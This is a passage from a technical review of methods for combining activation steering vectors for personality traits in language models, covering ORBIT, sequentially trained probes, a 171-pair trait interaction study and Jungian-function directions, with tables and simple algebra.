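ORBIT scores higher even with a single trait, when no other trait can interfere. Ghasemi and colleagues think this is because a rotation preserves length and so can be applied at every layer without damaging the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the lead hardly grows when traits are combined, so better handling of interference explains little of it. In the other two models, the lead at least doubles from one trait to three, which is better evidence that ORBIT helps with combinations.

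With three conversational tones, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other, and addition was slightly ahead in two of the three models. The judge scored only the target traits, so the results don't show whether other traits changed.

Another problem is that a vector added at one layer changes the activations that reach the next steered layer. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) address this by training the probes in sequence. They use the first trait's probe as a steering vector, then train the next trait's probe on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations steered by that vector at random strengths.

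For a linear discriminant, some algebra shows what this does. Let v₁ be the first vector's push as it arrives at the later layer, and let σ² be the variance of its random strength. The within-group covariance becomes Σ_W + σ²v₁v₁ᵀ, and the new probe's response to v₁ shrinks by a factor of

1 / (1 + σ² v₁ᵀΣ_W⁻¹v₁)

If the strength varies enough, the second probe becomes nearly orthogonal to the first push. This method accounts for how the intervening layers have changed that push, which orthogonalising the vectors in advance does not. In a poster on the method, Hoppe and colleagues report that it gives Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen models a better trade-off between reaching the target personality and keeping the text fluent than simpler baselines do.

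### What happens across 171 pairs

Zeng and colleagues tested every pair of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5, the strongest setting they used for single traits. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it "steerable" if the unsteered score was below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10 points.

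They then compared each trait's score in the pair with its best score when steered alone. A pair is constructive if both traits reach 50 and neither falls by more than 20 points, dominant if one trait stays high while the other falls by more than 20, and destructive if both fall by more than 20.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
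| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

A third of the pairs of steerable traits collapsed, but no pair that included a natural trait did. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors because, in a bad combination, the natural, default trait persists and the steerable one does not.

Only three of the 19 traits are natural, and each of the 51 pairs without a collapse includes at least one of those three. The researchers also ran each pair only once, in one model. The difference is still too large to dismiss, since at a collapse rate of one third, about 17 of the 51 pairs would have collapsed.

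Some of the collapses probably result from steering too strongly. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length, both added at full strength, sum to a vector 1.41 times as long as either alone, and strong steering damages text. The pairs that collapse include angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, whose meanings do not conflict. Repeating the tests with each sum scaled down to the length of one vector would show how many pairs still collapse.

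The researchers used the same coefficients for mixed pairs, so excessive steering strength does not explain why those pairs avoided the problem. A natural trait's vector may be shorter, or it may push the model towards text that it already writes well. A ceiling like the one for compassion could also keep the natural trait's score from falling.

### Directions extracted for two targets at once

Another approach is to extract a direction for the combination of traits and compare it with the single-trait directions. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* does this for eight personality functions: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. The researchers treat the functions as convenient targets, without endorsing Jung's theory.

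They generated self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, and had three models play the characters and answer a questionnaire. For a single function, they subtracted the mean activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and did the same. They then looked for the weights that best reproduce the joint direction:

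u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The residual, the part left over after the fit, has a length between 0 (a perfect fit) and 1 (no fit). It is perpendicular to the fitted part, so one minus its squared length is the share of the target's squared length that the two functions explain. The table shows averages over twelve joint targets, and the shares for unrelated functions are approximate.

| Model | Residual, own two functions | Share explained | Residual, unrelated functions | Share explained |
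|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 84% | 0.77 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 87% | 0.77 | 38% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 93% | 0.38 | 82% |

The researchers call the residuals substantial and conclude that single-function directions capture only part of a joint target. The fit looks better than this conclusion suggests when it is expressed as shares. In Gemma, however, unrelated functions fit almost as well, so most of the agreement there comes from something common to all the directions.

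Sampling noise could account for much of the residual. If directions from single character pairs have a cosine of 0.595 with each other, as Geng and colleagues found, two directions built from ten pairs each would have a cosine of about 0.94. Fitting one to the other would leave a residual of 0.35, even though both represent the same trait. The 0.595 comes from another model and dataset, and characters who appear in both the joint and the single groups would make the residual smaller. The researchers could test this explanation by comparing two versions of each joint direction, extracted from separate sets of characters.

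Introverted sensing combined with extraverted intuition has the worst fit in all three models, with residuals of 0.60 to 0.68. This consistency makes the poor fit harder to dismiss as noise.

The researchers steered with only one joint direction, which combined introverted thinking and extraverted intuition in the Llama model. Both questionnaire scores moved together. They did not steer with the fitted sum, so a good geometric fit does not yet show that adding the single vectors would have the same effect. The scores are also self-reports, and Kocielnik and colleagues could change self-reports without changing behaviour.

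### What predicted a successful combination

In the largest test, cosine was a poor predictor of how pairs of vectors would combine. Zeng and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.13 for constructive pairs, −0.02 for dominant pairs and 0.24 for destructive pairs. The pairs that collapsed had the most similar vectors on average, not the most opposed. If all the vectors were equally long, a cosine of 0.24 would make the combined vector 12% longer than a cosine of −0.02 would, which fits the idea that some pairs were steered too strongly. But these averages mix natural and steerable traits, so comparing cosines within the 120 pairs of steerable traits would be a fairer test.

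When two steering vectors are added, their relative lengths determine which one dominates the sum, and the length of the sum determines how far the model moves from its normal state. Researchers can control both, and unless they do, they cannot distinguish interference between traits from the effects of a badly chosen steering strength.

The choice of layer affected how strongly a vector worked more than whether it worked independently of other vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the "careless" vector of Feng and colleagues produced a score of 84 at layer 20, but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25. Their test of outgoing and compassionate vectors gave nearly the same result at every layer from 18 to 22, and extraversion never moved by more than 1.2 points. However, this test covered only a narrow range of layers and one pair of vectors.

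In the study by Zeng and colleagues, default behaviour predicted which pairs avoided a collapse, but the steerable trait still lost out in 22 of the 48 mixed pairs. A stable default score also does not show that the vectors act separately, because a score near its ceiling can hide side effects.

Measuring each vector's effect on every target score is more direct than relying on any of these. By the gradient argument, the effect of a sum of small pushes should be the sum of their separate effects. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one would then give a compassion score of 72, but the measured score was 85. The 13-point gap is an interaction that could not have been found by testing each vector alone.
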